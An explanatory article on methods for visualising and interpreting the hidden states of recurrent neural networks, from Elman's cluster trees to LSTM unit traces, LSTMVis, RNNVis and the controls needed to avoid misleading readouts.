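# Visualising the hidden states of recurrent neural networks: methods, findings and why the area is understudied

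## What is a hidden state, and what does it mean to visualise one?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time. At every step, it applies the same update to combine the new item with its hidden state, a vector of numbers carried over from the previous step. The result is the new hidden state. This vector serves as the network's working memory, but its numbers have no labels. Visualising it means choosing a readout, which is any rule that turns those numbers into something a person can inspect, such as a colour, a position on a plot or a ranked list of words. RNNs were a standard tool for text until the transformer, which processes all the items of a text together, displaced them in the years after 2017. State-space models such as Mamba have since brought recurrence back into language modelling.

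Researchers have inspected these vectors since at least the late 1980s. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, generated by a program from 29 words. Elman encoded each word as 31 bits with a single bit on, so the inputs contained no information that *cat* is more similar to *mouse* than to *smash*. After six passes through the text, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through once more, saved the hidden vector at each of the roughly 27,000 words and averaged the vectors for each distinct word. Hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest vectors first and then joins the groups, arranged the 29 averages in a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns, then divided the nouns into animate and inanimate, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small.

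In a footnote, Elman credits Tony Plate with an objection to this tree. Words of one category tend to follow similar words, so their averaged vectors would resemble each other even in an untrained network. Elman therefore also clustered all the individual vectors and reports the same tree, with no occurrence of a word on another word's branch. This addresses the averaging but does not fully answer the objection, because an untrained network also receives similar contexts for similar words. Clustering the vectors of an untrained network would have been a more direct control, but Elman does not report doing so.

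### The update, line by line

With tanh as the squashing function, the plain RNN in Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, a textbook chapter, comes to two lines:

$$h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

$$\hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(V h_t)$$

$x_t$ is the vector for the item at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the old state. The matrix $W$ weights the input, $U$ weights the old state, and tanh maps each sum into the range from −1 to 1. In the second line, $V$ turns the new state into one score for each possible output, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the three matrices, which stay the same at every step of a sequence while the state changes. A unit is one coordinate of the state (some papers say "cell" or "neuron"). Many networks stack several such layers, each with its own state, which is the input to the next layer.

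Plain RNNs are hard to train on long dependencies. Training measures the error in the output and passes it backwards through every earlier update to work out how each weight contributed. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) showed that each step back multiplies the error by a factor that depends on the weights and on the slope of the squashing function. For the logistic function, a common choice at the time, the slope never exceeds 0.25, so the factor is smaller than 1 along any path whose weights stay below 4. A factor of 0.9 leaves less than 0.003 per cent of the error after 100 steps, so the network learns almost nothing about what happened that far back.

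Their remedy, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, carries a second vector, the cell state $c$. In its modern form, without the constant bias terms, the update is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1})\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1})\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1})\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1})\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
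\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The first three lines compute the input gate $i$, the forget gate $f$ and the output gate $o$, each with one value per unit. The fourth line computes the candidate $g$, the new content that can be added to the cell state. The fifth keeps a fraction $f$ of the old cell state and adds a fraction $i$ of the candidate. The last passes a fraction $o$ of the squashed cell state to the rest of the network as the hidden state $h$.

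The name "forget gate" is slightly misleading, since a high value means that the unit keeps more of its content. With no new input, a unit loses half its content in about 69 steps if its forget gate stays at 0.99, and in about seven steps if it stays at 0.9. The 1997 design had no forget gate. Old content carried over with a weight of exactly 1, which also let the error pass backwards through the cell without shrinking. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report that their networks could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

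The gates allow a single unit to record, for example, whether the text is inside a quotation. Suppose the opening and closing marks are different characters. On an ordinary character the unit needs $f=1$ and $i=0$, so that nothing changes. On an opening mark it needs $i=1$ and $g=1$, which writes a 1, and on a closing mark it needs $f=0$ and $i=0$, which erases it. If the same character serves for both marks, the gates must also depend on $h_{t-1}$, because the same input must then have opposite effects. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) call writing such weights by hand a simple exercise. Their character-level study asked whether training on real text ever produces them.

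*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, as a simpler alternative to the LSTM. The GRU has no separate cell state. A reset gate $r$ scales the old state inside the candidate $\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$, and an update gate $z$ mixes the old state with the candidate in $h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$. Karpathy and colleagues swap $z$ and $1-z$, so a high update gate value preserves the old state in Cho and colleagues' equation but overwrites it in theirs.

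### Prediction as the training task

Most of the networks whose hidden states researchers have visualised are language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is the piece of text that the model takes in at one step, which may be a character, a word or part of a word. In the training that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the network outputs its probabilities $\hat{y}_t$ at each position, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over the whole text. At the next position the network receives the true token, whatever it had predicted. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each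 position.

The training signal contains no explicit labels for quotations, plurals or line lengths. If a unit tracks one of them, the natural explanation is that doing so lowers the loss. For example, a closing quotation mark is likely only after an opening one, so tracking whether a quotation is open improves prediction. The unit could also track the property by accident.

The choice of token also affects what a picture can show. The blog post *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* (2025) points out that the tokeniser of GPT-2, an early transformer language model, splits "The fat cat" into three tokens. A character-level network reads the same phrase in eleven steps and has a new state after each letter and space, so a reader can lay the state over the printed text letter by letter. Such a network has to learn that words exist, but it needs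 only a small alphabet. Karpathy and colleagues used 87 characters for *War and Peace*.

### Why look at the state

An RNN's earlier inputs can affect its later predictions only through the state, because the update at step $t$ depends on $x_1$ to $x_{t-1}$ only through $h_{t-1}$ and, in an LSTM, $c_{t-1}$. Two different texts that leave exactly the same state must therefore lead to the same predictions for any continuation. If an early word changes a late prediction, it must also have changed the state at every step in between. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence *The flights the airline was canceling were full*. If a network favours *were* over *was* after *canceling* because *flights* is plural, its state has to carry that information across four words, including the singular noun *airline*.

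In a network with several layers, the argument applies to the states of all the layers together, and a single layer may not contain the fact in question. The combined states are still a small place to search, and their size does not grow with the length of the text. A transformer has no such bottleneck. *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* explains that the number of its working vectors grows with the number of tokens.

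Two early experiments support this argument. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained networks of Elman's type on strings from a small artificial grammar. Their cluster analyses showed that the hidden vectors encoded information about the entire path so far, to the extent that it mattered for prediction. Elman replaced *man* everywhere with an invented word, *zog*, and ran the new sentences through his trained sentence network without further training. The averaged vector for *zog* took the place in the cluster tree that *man* had held. Context must have largely determined that position, since training had never changed the input weights for the new word. Elman therefore warns against treating hidden vectors as representations of words, because they also reflect what came before.

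The argument shows only that the state contains whatever information the network uses from the past. A person may not be able to read that information in the state, and the network may not use everything the state contains.

### What there is to see

The simplest visualisation is the trace of one unit, which shows its value at each step as a curve along the text or as a colour behind each character. In an LSTM, the traces of $c$ and $h$ can differ sharply. When a unit's output gate is near 0, $h$ is near 0 even if $c$ is large, so a plot of $h$ alone can miss information stored in $c$ that reaches $h$ only later.

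A single unit's trace may be readable in an LSTM because the gates act coordinate by coordinate. Each unit's cell state passes to the next step without mixing directly with those of other units, whereas in a plain RNN the matrix $U$ mixes all the units at every step. But a network does not have to store each fact in a single unit. Elman trained a tiny network with two hidden units on a stream of bits, and one unit was highly active when successive bits were the same and the other when they alternated. He expected larger networks to use a distributed representation, in which information spreads over many units and the activity of any one of them may mean nothing in isolation. Suppose that unit 1 holds $a+b$ and unit 2 holds $a-b$, where $a$ marks quotations and $b$ marks the position in the line. Neither trace looks like a record of quotations, but half their sum is exactly $a$.

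Researchers can also plot the whole vector. Each state is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and the states form a path as the network reads a text. Elman's trees discard the order of the states, as he acknowledged. He proposed instead using principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the vectors vary most, and drawing the path along those. Such a plot can show whether the state settles, drifts or returns to where it began. It omits every other direction, so two states that appear at the same point on the plot may be far apart in the full space.

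A third approach decodes information from the vector instead of examining its geometry. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a known property from the hidden vector alone, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the vector contains information about the property, even when no single unit shows it. However, the success may come from the probe's training rather than the network's. A flexible enough probe may learn to infer the property from raw traces of the words, and some properties are easy to guess without the vector. A useful comparison is to train the same probe on an untrained network, a control missing from Elman's cluster analysis.

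A lens maps an internal vector to the model's vocabulary and returns the words that score highest, so researchers don't need to list properties to look for in advance. The matrix $V$ already does this for the last layer of a plain RNN, where the result is the model's prediction. A lens therefore becomes informative when researchers apply it to earlier layers or to other internal vectors.

### Correlation and causation

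All of these readouts yield correlations. When Karpathy and colleagues show a unit that switches on inside quotations, the picture shows that the unit's value correlates with quotations in the displayed text. The unit might actually be tracking something that usually accompanies quotations, such as short sentences or the word *said*. It might also track quotations reliably but have little or no influence on the output, because its outgoing weights are close to zero. A successful probe doesn't rule out this lack of influence either.

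To find out whether the network depends on a unit, an experimenter has to change it. Ablation means removing a unit, or a direction that spans several units, usually by setting it to zero, and measuring what the network can no longer do. If a unit tracks whether a quotation is open, removing it should lower the probability of the closing mark where one is due and leave most other predictions unchanged. An equal rise in the loss on every character would suggest general damage. Clamping means holding a unit at a chosen value while the network runs. Holding the quotation unit at its "inside" value during ordinary narrative should make a closing mark more likely, even though no quotation is open.

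Interventions can also mislead. Zero is not always a neutral value, and for a unit that normally sits at 0.8 outside quotations, it may itself be a strong signal. In an LSTM, setting $h$ to zero for one step hides the unit's content without erasing it, because the content survives in $c$ and can reappear at the next step. If an ablation changes nothing, the unit may be irrelevant, or other units may hold the same information. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an experiment that removes the units together.

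## How is one unit's activity read along a text?

To read a single unit, a researcher runs a trained network over a text, records the unit's value after every token and compares the values with the text. The weights stay frozen. The text should be held out of training so that the recorded values don't merely reflect a memorised passage. Karpathy and colleagues used 80 per cent of *War and Peace* for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing, which left about 300,000 characters in each held-out part.

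### From the recording to the coloured page

At each step the researcher saves $c$, $h$ and the three gates for every unit. For a one-layer LSTM with 512 units, that makes 2,560 numbers per character, or about 3 gigabytes for 300,000 characters at four bytes per number. The program has to carry the state over from one chunk of text to the next. If it resets the state at the start of every chunk, a quotation that crosses the boundary will disappear from the trace even if the network is able to track it.

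The next choice is whether to show the cell state $c$ or the hidden state $h$. Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character by $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. A plot of $h$ can look quite different when the output gate $o$ is nearly closed. With $c = 2$ and $o = 0.05$, $\tanh(c)$ is 0.96 and $h$ is 0.05, so the same unit at the same step is deep blue in one plot and almost blank in the other. Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate in their networks was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and found no unit whose output gate stayed shut or open throughout, so the difference between the two plots varies along the text. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, found cell states easier to work with than hidden states.

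The choice of scale also affects which changes are visible. In an LSTM, $c$ is unbounded because each step can add to it, but tanh compresses large values, so 2 becomes 0.96 and 10 becomes 1.00. A unit that counted down from 10 to 2 would look almost constant after tanh, so a suspected counter is better plotted as raw $c$. Scaling each unit's colours to its own lowest and highest values can instead exaggerate small changes, making a unit that moves only between 0.01 and 0.02 look as varied as one that moves between −1 and 1.

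The sign of a unit's activity is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of the unit's candidate and of every weight applied to its output leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Karpathy and colleagues use blue for positive values, whereas Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) use it for negative values in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Strobelt and colleagues drew each unit's state values as a line instead of using colour, reasoning that people judge position more accurately than hue. A grid of coloured cells also makes neighbouring units look related, although their order in the vector is arbitrary.

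The values need to be aligned carefully with the text, because the state at step $t$ already includes character $t$ and is used to predict character $t+1$. When the display puts each state over the character just read, a unit that tracks quotations changes colour on the opening mark and changes back on the closing mark. Putting each state over the character it helps to predict shifts the colours one place to the right, so a unit's response to a mark can look like a prediction of the next letter.

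The researcher should turn the pattern seen in the coloured text into a hypothesis precise enough for a program to check. An example is "This unit's value is above zero from each opening quotation mark up to the character before the closing mark, and below zero everywhere else." "This unit is about quotations" is too vague. The test needs text that wasn't used to choose the unit, so a researcher might choose it on the validation set and test it on the test set. Separate accuracy rates for characters inside and outside quotations are more informative than a single figure. If quotations make up 20 per cent of the text, a unit that is always negative has an overall accuracy of 80 per cent, but its accuracy is 100 per cent outside quotations and zero inside them.

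### A quotation unit built by hand

A toy LSTM unit makes the procedure concrete. Suppose that the text uses the same straight mark to open and close quotations, and that the unit starts at $c = -1$. On a quotation mark, $f = 0$, $i = 1$ and $g = \tanh(-5h)$, where $h$ is the unit's own previous output. On any other character, $f = 1$ and $i = 0$. The output gate stays at 1, so $h = \tanh(c)$. Here is the unit's trace on the eight characters of `a "no" b`:

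| Character | $f$ | $i$ | $g$ | $c$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | −1.000 | −0.762 |
| a | 1 | 0 | no effect | −1.000 | −0.762 |
| space | 1 | 0 | no effect | −1.000 | −0.762 |
| " | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.761 |
| n | 1 | 0 | no effect | 0.999 | 0.761 |
| o | 1 | 0 | no effect | 0.999 | 0.761 |
| " | 0 | 1 | −0.999 | −0.999 | −0.761 |
| space | 1 | 0 | no effect | −0.999 | −0.761 |
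| b | 1 | 0 | no effect | −0.999 | −0.761 |

At the first mark, the old output is −0.762, so the candidate is $\tanh(3.81) = 0.999$, and the unit replaces its content with that value. At the second mark, the old output is positive, so the candidate is negative. The gates respond only to the character, but the same mark has opposite effects because the candidate depends on the old output.

The factor of 5 restores the value to nearly full strength at each mark. With a factor of 1, the unit would store 0.64 at the first mark and −0.51 at the second, and the signal would fade with every quotation. The starting value must also be nonzero, because from $c = 0$ the candidate is $\tanh(0) = 0$ and the unit would stay at zero.

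This toy unit tracks whether the number of quotation marks so far is odd, which in most prose is the same as being inside a quotation. But when a speech runs over several paragraphs, English traditionally puts an opening mark on every paragraph and a closing mark only on the last. The unit would therefore flip to "outside" at the second paragraph, in the middle of the speech. This difference would show up in a trace over a multi-paragraph speech but not in one over ordinary dialogue.

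A trained unit's forget gate never quite reaches 1, so without new input the unit gradually loses its content. At a constant gate value $f$, it keeps a fraction $f^n$ after $n$ characters. One of the quotations Karpathy and colleagues show is about 230 characters long. Over that distance, a forget gate of 0.99 keeps about 10 per cent of the value, and one of 0.999 keeps about 79 per cent. To keep half, the gate must be about 0.997. All three values count as saturated under the 0.9 threshold, but a gate at exactly 0.9 would keep only about three parts in a hundred billion. A plot of how often a gate exceeds 0.9 therefore can't show whether a unit holds its content through a long quotation.

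Leakage also weakens the next flip. With a forget gate of 0.99, the toy unit's $c$ falls to about 0.10 by the end of the 230 characters, so the closing mark writes −0.46 instead of −0.999. The sign is still right, but the narration starts from a weaker value, and after another 230 characters the next opening mark writes only 0.22. The restoring factor of 5 can offset this leakage indefinitely only if the marks are less than about 160 characters apart. With a forget gate of 0.999, the first closing mark still writes −0.997.

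If the text were coloured by the leaky unit's activity, a quotation would start dark and fade. A trained network can prevent the fading by keeping the input gate slightly open and adding a small value of the same sign at each ordinary character. The trace of $c$ alone would then look like perfect storage. The recorded gates show whether the unit is holding its content or continually renewing it.

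### Picking one unit out of hundreds

The oldest method of choosing a unit is to look at the traces of many units and keep those whose activity seems to follow some property of the text. This method needs no labels and can reveal a property that nobody had thought of. It is also slow, and it favours properties that are easy to see on a page.

If the text has annotations, such as a mark on every character inside a quotation, a program can rank the units by how strongly their traces correlate with the annotations. This is fast, but it finds only properties that someone has already labelled, and one unit will always rank first even if it matches poorly.

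A sparse probe is a linear classifier used to find a small set of units together. Its training adds a penalty on the total size of its weights, usually $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, to the ordinary loss. As $\lambda$ rises, more weights become exactly zero, and the units with nonzero weights are the candidates. A probe of this kind found the sentiment unit in a network trained on product reviews. If two units carry nearly the same signal, the penalty may leave a weight on only one of them, so finding a single unit doesn't prove that the others lack the information.

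In the last common method, the researcher sorts all positions in a corpus by the unit's value and reads the contexts at the top of the list. Twenty contexts that are all quotations can suggest that the unit tracks quotation, but the same unit may take moderately high values in thousands of passages with no quotation, which the top twenty leave out. The researcher can find such passages by also reading random samples from the middle of the range.

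### LSTMVis: select, match, align

LSTMVis, an interactive tool by Strobelt and colleagues, starts from a passage instead of a unit. The user selects a range of words and sets a threshold $\ell$, and the tool finds every unit whose value is at least $\ell$ throughout the range. The user can narrow this set by requiring the units to be below the threshold on the word before or after. In one illustration, the user selects *a little prince* at a threshold of 0.3, raises the threshold to 0.6, and then keeps only the units that are below it at both the preceding *of* and the full stop that follows.

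In the matching step, the tool searches the corpus for other ranges with a similar set of active units. It ranks the candidates by the size of the overlap, $|\mathcal{S}_1 \cap \mathcal{S}_2|$, where $\mathcal{S}_1$ is the selected set and $\mathcal{S}_2$ is the set active throughout the candidate range. It breaks ties in favour of candidates with fewer additional active units, and then by the length of the range. The user sees the 50 best matches, one per row. In the aligning step, the tool colours the matched words by an annotation, such as part of speech, to make any shared pattern easy to see.

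Strobelt and colleagues applied these steps to a two-layer LSTM with 650 units, trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus that includes *Wall Street Journal* articles. They selected *a very marked improvement* and required the units to switch off at *improvement*. The matches were all noun phrases but began with different words. A selection that started with *has invited* returned various verb phrases, although the network had not been trained to recognise phrases of either kind.

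Strobelt and colleagues write that their tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis", so they worked outside it to compute the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus. A two-dimensional projection of these on-off patterns largely separated the two kinds of phrase. This is much better evidence than 50 matches because it includes the phrases that fit badly, though it concerns sets of units rather than single units. For text, they found that single units with a readable meaning were rare, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. But in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, some single units stayed on from the start of a standard progression until it resolved.

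The matching step has a built-in bias because it retrieves passages in which the chosen units are active. It can show that these units are active on noun phrases, but not how many noun phrases leave them inactive. It also counts only values above the threshold, so it would never select a unit that marks noun phrases by going to −0.9, even though that unit would give the network the same information.

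An outside application of LSTMVis shows how easily matches can be mistaken for a test of what a unit represents. Evermann, Rehse and Fettke (2016), in *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning*, trained an LSTM on logs of loan applications, treating each event in a case as a word. In LSTMVis they selected two successive events, the decline of an application and the end of the case. The tool returned more instances of the same two events, some with another event in between, and they concluded that the unit appears to represent the ending of declined cases. The matches would fit equally well with a unit that responds to the decline event and stays active for a step or two. One could separate the two readings by examining the unit in cases that continue for several events after a decline, and by counting how often it is active when no application has been declined.

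### Words, predictions and test signals

RNNVis, the tool of Ming and colleagues, summarises each unit by the words that change it most. For every occurrence of a word $w$, the program records the change in the state, $\Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, or $\Delta c_t$ for an LSTM. The average over all $N_w$ occurrences is the expected response:

$$\hat{s}(w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{t:\,x_t = w} \Delta h_t$$

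A unit is then described by the words that produce its largest responses in absolute value. Ming and colleagues objected that earlier work had shown a few easily interpreted units, whereas in their experiments each word changed almost every unit. Their tool therefore also groups units and words together, and shows each group of units next to the words it responds to.

In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, the groups of words made grammatical sense. One contained *with*, *for*, *by* and *as*, and another contained *would*, *could*, *should* and *will*. Units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as *buy* and *sell*, but with opposite signs. Ming and colleagues think similar words produce similar responses because of the network's update, not because of the word vectors alone. But the update takes the word vectors as input, so words with similar vectors would produce similar responses even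 if the update had learned nothing about grammar.

A second case is better evidence for the tool's usefulness. Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and noticed that strong negative words such as *worst* were missing from the display. They found that the training data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained, test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.9 per cent and the missing words appeared.

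The averaging can hide what a unit does, as the toy quotation unit shows. An opening mark changes its $c$ by about +2 and a closing mark by about −2. Since the two marks are the same character, the expected response is close to zero, and the quotation mark would be absent from the unit's ranked list of words. A user who relied on that list would miss the unit, even though it is easy to read in a trace. RNNVis can also display the spread of responses to a word, which would make the unit easy to spot.

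Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019), in *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, translate whole vectors into predicted words. For each kind of vector, such as the cell state or the candidate after gating, they train a separate linear classifier to predict the next word from that vector alone. A small bar chart shows the likeliest words. A rectangle beside it takes the colour of the dominant part of speech and fades to white when none dominates. Readers can then compare different stages of the update, which raw activations do not allow.

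Sawatzky and colleagues tested the method on a two-layer LSTM with 300 units per layer. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 70 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing uniformly among 70 words. The network itself scored 66.5. The classifier that read the top layer's hidden state $h$ reached 70, while the perplexity from the same layer's cell state $c$ was several orders of magnitude higher. The LSTM computes $h$ from $c$ by applying only a tanh and the output gate. They infer that the cell state holds information for later steps and becomes a usable prediction only after gating.

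That may be right, but the size of the gap suggests another cause as well. A classifier that ignored its input and gave every word in the vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity of 14,787, the number of words, and one that only reproduced the words' frequencies would do considerably better. A perplexity several orders of magnitude above 70 is close to 14,787 or higher. This suggests that the classifier fitted $c$ badly, perhaps because the values of $c$ are unbounded. If so, the perplexity doesn't show how much information $c$ contains.

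The same problem affects their worked example, the sentence *"we stand in solidarity," she emphasized.* After *she*, the part of the top layer's memory carried over from the previous step weakly favours a noun, while the newly written part and the sum of the two favour a verb. Showing the two parts of the LSTM update as competing predictions is an attractive idea, but the classifiers are least accurate on the carried-over memory and the sum, so the colours are weak evidence about what the network was doing.

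In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) replace text with two standard engineering signals, a sudden step from 0 to 1 and a sine wave. They take one unit, with its input and recurrent weights, out of the trained network and feed it each signal. The step response shows how far the unit's output moves and how long it takes to settle near its final value. The sine wave shows how strongly the unit responds and whether it keeps the input's rhythm. These measurements classify units as fast or slow and as strong or weak, without anyone having to guess what the units represent.

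Hasani and colleagues then removed single units from networks with 128 units, trained on four kinds of data. In the networks for handwritten digits and carbon dioxide levels, removing a unit with a strong response did more damage. In the network for protein structure, the responses predicted no clear differences between units, and removing units revealed none. The result for stock prices was less clear, and the larger effects were mostly at the extremes of the ranking. The curves compared were smoothed over 23 units, so they are better evidence for a trend across units than for a conclusion about any one unit.

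The method identifies units worth examining, but it can't show what they track. An isolated unit also lacks the signals it normally receives from its neighbours. If the test switched the quotation-mark signal on and left it on, the toy quotation unit would flip at every time step and never settle.

### How a trace misleads

A published trace is usually the best of many. One well-chosen trace is enough to prove that a network contains a readable unit, which was the question Karpathy and colleagues had asked, but it does not show how common such units are. Readers cannot judge this when researchers display selected units without reporting how many they examined. Researchers can address the problem with little effort by reporting that number and including a few traces chosen at random.

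Selection can also produce a match by chance. Suppose a passage has three quotations and three stretches of narration, and a network has 512 slow units, each with a sign that is random in each stretch and constant within it. The chance that a given unit is positive in all three quotations and negative in all the narration is 1 in 64, so about eight units will show this pattern. About eight more will show the exact reverse, which looks equally convincing. Even if the passage is a thousand characters long, it contains only six independent observations. With 20 stretches, the expected number of accidental matches, counting both patterns, falls to about 0.001.

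Real units do not behave like coin tosses, and many respond to the same words, so the true number could be higher or lower. An accidental match fails on new text, so the test passage has to be separate from the one that suggested the hypothesis. Another check is to shift the annotations along the trace by a few thousand characters and recompute the agreement. Both series still change as slowly as before, but any real connection between them is lost. If the shifted labels match some unit nearly as well as the true labels do, the original match is weak evidence that the unit tracks the annotated feature.

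A correlate is harder to detect because the correlation also holds in new text of the same kind. Suppose a unit tracks the informal vocabulary of speech and ignores quotation marks. In a novel, it will be active in most quotations, in both the displayed chapter and the test chapters. The vocabulary and quotation-mark hypotheses give different predictions only where one feature occurs without the other, as in informal narration or a quoted legal document. Such passages may be rare in the corpus, but a researcher can write them. The simplest way is to delete the quotation marks from a dialogue and leave every word in place. A unit that tracks the marks should then no longer be active in the quotation, while the activity of a unit that tracks vocabulary should hardly change.

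How useful an untrained network is as a control depends on how far back the claimed memory reaches. Karpathy and colleagues started all weights between −0.08 and 0.08, which are so small that every forget gate begins close to 0.5 and a unit loses 99.9 per cent of its content in ten steps. Such a network could not hold a quotation for 230 characters before training, so a unit that does so reliably must have learned to. But a unit could respond to commas or prepositions without training, because random weights already give each input word its own effect on the state. The noun-phrase patterns in Strobelt and colleagues' work are closer to this second case, because a phrase is short and its words largely reveal its type. Strobelt and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the separation training produced.

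## Which readable units did character-level models contain?

Karpathy and colleagues looked for readable units in networks trained on two very different texts. One was *War and Peace*, with 3,258,246 characters of English prose and almost no markup. The other was the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with 6,206,996 characters, 101 of them distinct. They avoided two standard datasets, the Penn Treebank and a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia, because both mix ordinary language with special markup.

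They trained plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs on each text, with one, two or three layers and in up to four sizes. The one-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 units (between 50,000 and 1.3 million parameters), and the other networks had roughly matching parameter counts. A second layer generally helped. LSTMs and GRUs performed about equally well, and both clearly beat the plain RNNs. At 400,000 parameters, the best test losses on *War and Peace* were 1.137 for an LSTM, 1.138 for a GRU and 1.239 for a plain RNN.

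The displayed units come from the best LSTM for each text. For the novel, this was a three-layer network with about 1.3 million parameters, which works out to roughly 240 units per layer, or a little over 700 in total.

### Units for lines, quotations and code

One unit starts each line at a high value and declines slowly with every character until the next newline. Lines in the *War and Peace* file are about 70 characters long, so the unit's value shows roughly how soon the line will end. Leakage alone could cause this decline, since a forget gate of 0.97 would reduce a value of 1 to 0.12 over 70 characters, with the fastest drop at the start. A forget gate near 1 and a small negative write at each character could also cause it, but the value would then fall at a steady rate.

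Another unit turns on inside quotations. In the Linux code, one unit turns on inside the parentheses around an `if` condition. C code uses parentheses in many other places, so this unit's activity depends on the keyword as well as the bracket. Another turns on inside comments and strings, the two places where C code can contain ordinary English. One more becomes more active as indentation increases, so it roughly tracks nesting depth.

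Karpathy's (2015) blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* shows four more units, from a network trained on Wikipedia's source text. The colours represent the hidden state $h$, not $\tanh(c)$ as in the paper. One unit is active inside web addresses. Another is active between the double square brackets that mark a link. It turns on only at the second opening bracket, so some other part of the network must record that the first has appeared. A third unit changes almost linearly between the opening and closing brackets. The last turns off sharply after the first *w* of *www*, which may help the network produce the right number of *w*s.

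### Memory beyond the training window

One quotation in the displayed text runs for about 230 characters, and the quotation unit stays on throughout. Yet Karpathy and colleagues trained the network by passing errors back through at most 100 characters, a common shortcut called truncated backpropagation through time. When the network predicted a closing mark badly, the correction therefore could not directly teach it to store an opening mark 230 characters earlier.

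They suggest that the unit developed on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalised to longer ones. This is plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every step. If an ordinary character leaves the unit unchanged after 90 steps, it should also do so after 200. However, the unit has to retain its value better than the shorter quotations require. A forget gate of 0.98 keeps 16 per cent of a value over 90 characters, which may be enough to predict a closing mark, but only 1 per cent over 230.

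Their comparison with simpler networks gives some support to the idea that the LSTM learns short patterns first. They trained feed-forward networks that saw only the last one, two, three or four characters, and measured how similar the LSTM's predictions were to each network's. Early in training, the LSTM behaved most like the one-character network, then most like the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn. But quotations are far longer than four characters, so the comparison doesn't show how the quotation unit developed.

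Hermans and Schrauwen (2013), in *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already reported a similar case in a network without gates. They trained plain tanh networks on a Wikipedia corpus of 1.4 billion characters, in sequences of 250. One network had five layers of 706 units, and every layer contributed directly to the output:

$$y_t = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5} U_i\, a_{i,t}\Big)$$

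Here $a_{i,t}$ is the state of layer $i$ and $U_i$ its output weights. The network adds the layers' contributions before the softmax, so one can plot how much each layer raises or lowers the score of a single character. Hermans and Schrauwen did this for the closing parenthesis. In a test passage with 296 characters between parentheses, the top layer raised that score for the whole stretch and stopped as soon as the parenthesis closed. They concluded that the network had learned something close to a stable state for "inside parentheses", because it could not have memorised phrases longer than its training sequences.

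They also looked for passages where this failed. When parentheses contained several sentences, the probability of a closing parenthesis dropped at the first full stop, although it didn't drop at the stops in abbreviations such as *e.g.* If a sentence began with a parenthesis, the probability never rose. The network couldn't handle nested parentheses either. A reader who saw only the 296-character passage would have thought the ability was much more general.

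Another of their experiments measured how long each layer remembered its input. They ran a network on two copies of a text, changed one character in one copy, and tracked the distance between the two sets of hidden states over the following characters. Averaged over 50,000 trials, the effect of the typo faded quickly in the three lower layers of the five-layer network and lasted longer in the top two. The layers of an untrained network differed far less, so training had produced most of the difference. Few later studies of single units include a comparison with an untrained network.

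### What the gates showed

Karpathy and colleagues also examined the gates of every unit, including units whose traces a reader could not interpret. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They plotted each gate as a circle, with the fraction of the test text on which it was right-saturated on the horizontal axis and the fraction on which it was left-saturated on the vertical axis. A forget gate in the bottom right corner is almost always open, so the unit nearly always keeps its content.

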